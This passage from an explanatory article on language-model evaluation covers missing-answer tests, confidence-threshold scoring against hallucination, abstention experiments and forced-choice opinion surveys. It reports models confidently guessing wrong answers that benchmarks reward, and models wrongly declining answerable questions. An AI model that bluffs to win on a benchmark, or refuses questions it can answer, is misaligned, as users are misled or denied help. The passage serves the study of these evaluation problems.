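| Qwen3 32B | 47.8% | 22.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.3% | 2.5% | 18.9% |

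Printing the option made a large difference for the Qwen models but little for the best Gemini model. Weak models seem to treat the printed list as complete, even when the instruction adds another answer. The study does not report how often models wrongly declined to answer when given the instruction, so the two methods cannot be fully compared.

In a harder version, the researchers merged the options for five questions about one passage into a single list and removed two right answers. The model had to match each question to an option or write "none". Readers can use the published rates to calculate coverage (the share of all questions that a model answered) and accuracy among those answers.

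| Model | Right, of questions with an answer | Wrongly declined | Coverage | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 20% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 14% | 62% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 5% | 85% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 0% | 100% | 41% |

The three Gemini models did about equally well on the questions whose correct answer was still on the list. But nearly half of all Flash-Lite's answers were false, compared with about one in six of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

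This experiment also separates an answer's format from its truth. Eltahir and colleagues used constrained decoding for the models they ran themselves, so those models could give only well-formed answers, including "none". Qwen3 8B still chose an option instead of "none" for 99.8% of the questions whose correct answer was missing. Removing the constraint changed its scores by at most 0.4 percentage points, so enforcing the format neither caused nor prevented the false answers.

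Gemini 3.8 Flash is the newest model in any of these missing-answer tests. It may do better with reasoning on than these results show, since the older reasoning models did well.

### The case against right-or-wrong scoring

A question can also have a right answer that the model cannot supply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer in the form DD-MM only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts, always in the requested form.

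As the forced-guess calculation showed, a test rewards such guesses if it gives a point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, score this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale and could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who try to raise scores on the other nine will therefore tend to favour models that guess.

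They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs one point, at 75% it costs three and at 90% it costs nine. (The paper prints two for 75%, but its own formula gives three.)

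They attribute errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as well as to scoring, and they derive a lower limit on the errors that pretraining produces. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. No scoring rule can supply a fact the model never learned, but a good rule could make it worthwhile to leave the answer out.

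### Do models follow the stated rule?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the proposal on 500 short factual questions. The 12 main models were different training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%.

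With the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold. The models were responding to the offer of a particular reply rather than weighing their chance of being right against the threshold.

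An ordinary request for brevity cut abstention from 20% to 9%. In a version of OLMo 3 7B that Moon had trained to abstain according to the threshold, "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions answered from 1% to over 93%. Perhaps short replies leave no room to express doubt. A format instruction that makes answers easier to extract can also make a model answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

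Moon also tried leaving the decision to software. The model always answers, and a second prompt asks it whether that answer is correct. The software uses questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimated chance of being right, and discards the answer if the estimate is too low. The table compares this method with two prompts. Its figures are averages for the 12 models per 100 questions, at a stated threshold of 50%, rounded to whole questions. The last three columns show scores for the same replies under different rules.

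| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong | No deduction | One point off per wrong answer | Three points off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: always answer | 100 | 47 | 53 | 47 | −6 | −112 |
| Prompt: answer or "I abstain" | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Always answer, then filter | 46 | 33 | 13 | 33 | 20 | −6 |

A different method scores highest under each rule. The two prompts tie with each other when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.8 points. An evaluator who reports only the accuracy of the answers given (47%, 82% and 71% before rounding) would prefer the "I abstain" prompt, but that prompt loses about 41 of the 47 right answers, while the filter loses 14.

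The filter must be calibrated on suitable questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less familiar subjects, it did worse at a 75% threshold than the "I abstain" prompt. Another kind of filter discards answers that change when the evaluator repeats the question, but the stronger models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested repeated most of their wrong answers.

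Larger models may be better at following an instruction to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 questions. They never answered when they should have abstained, but they wrongly declined 10% of the answerable questions, or at most five. Moon also describes a later case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

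These results count against the proposal to state the rule in the prompt, but they do not refute the claim about incentives. That claim is mainly about how developers train and select models, and a model trained on right-or-wrong scores may not have learned to weigh a penalty stated in a prompt. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. Moon had less success with training. The version of OLMo 3 trained on two thresholds answered 17% of questions at a 30% threshold, which it had not been trained on, but 31% at the stricter 50% threshold, where it should have answered fewer. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, though at 75% the model still did no better than if it had always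 abstained.

### Forced answers to opinion questions

On a factual test, an evaluator can at least compare a forced answer with a reference answer. Questions about opinions and values have no reference answer, so the evaluator can't tell from a forced answer alone whether it misrepresents the model.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examines this problem using the Political Compass Test, which asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with political statements and has no neutral option. Most earlier studies that gave the test to language models forced them to choose one of its answers. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed depending on how the prompt forced the choice, how it worded the statements, and whether the models could reply at length.

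There are good reasons to use forced choice. Every model answers on the same scale, which may also be the scale that people used in a survey. Scoring takes little compute and needs no LLM grader. If two models both write balanced essays about a tax, it is hard to tell which one supports it more, but a forced choice may reveal a difference.

The difference may also exist only under that prompt. *My Answer is C* found that chat models often refused survey questions, but first-token scoring records a letter even when the model refuses. That letter is poor evidence of what a user would see. Adding "no opinion" to the label set partly fixes this, but Moon's experiment suggests that naming a way to decline can by itself change how often models use it.

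Answer options can change a model's reasoning as well as its final choice. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what the characters in a story believe, which have right answers. Removing the options substantially improved the accuracy of reasoning models, but lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%. When the options were present, the reasoning models often looked for ways to justify one of them instead of working through the story. If the same happens with opinion questions, a list of positions could shape the view a model reports, although this experiment did not test that.

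For opinion questions, it is safer to collect free replies to at least a sample of the items and check how often they agree with the forced choices. The free replies still need to be sorted into categories. If an LLM grader sorts them, it needs a label for replies that take no position. Otherwise, it will have to assign a position to replies that don't take one.
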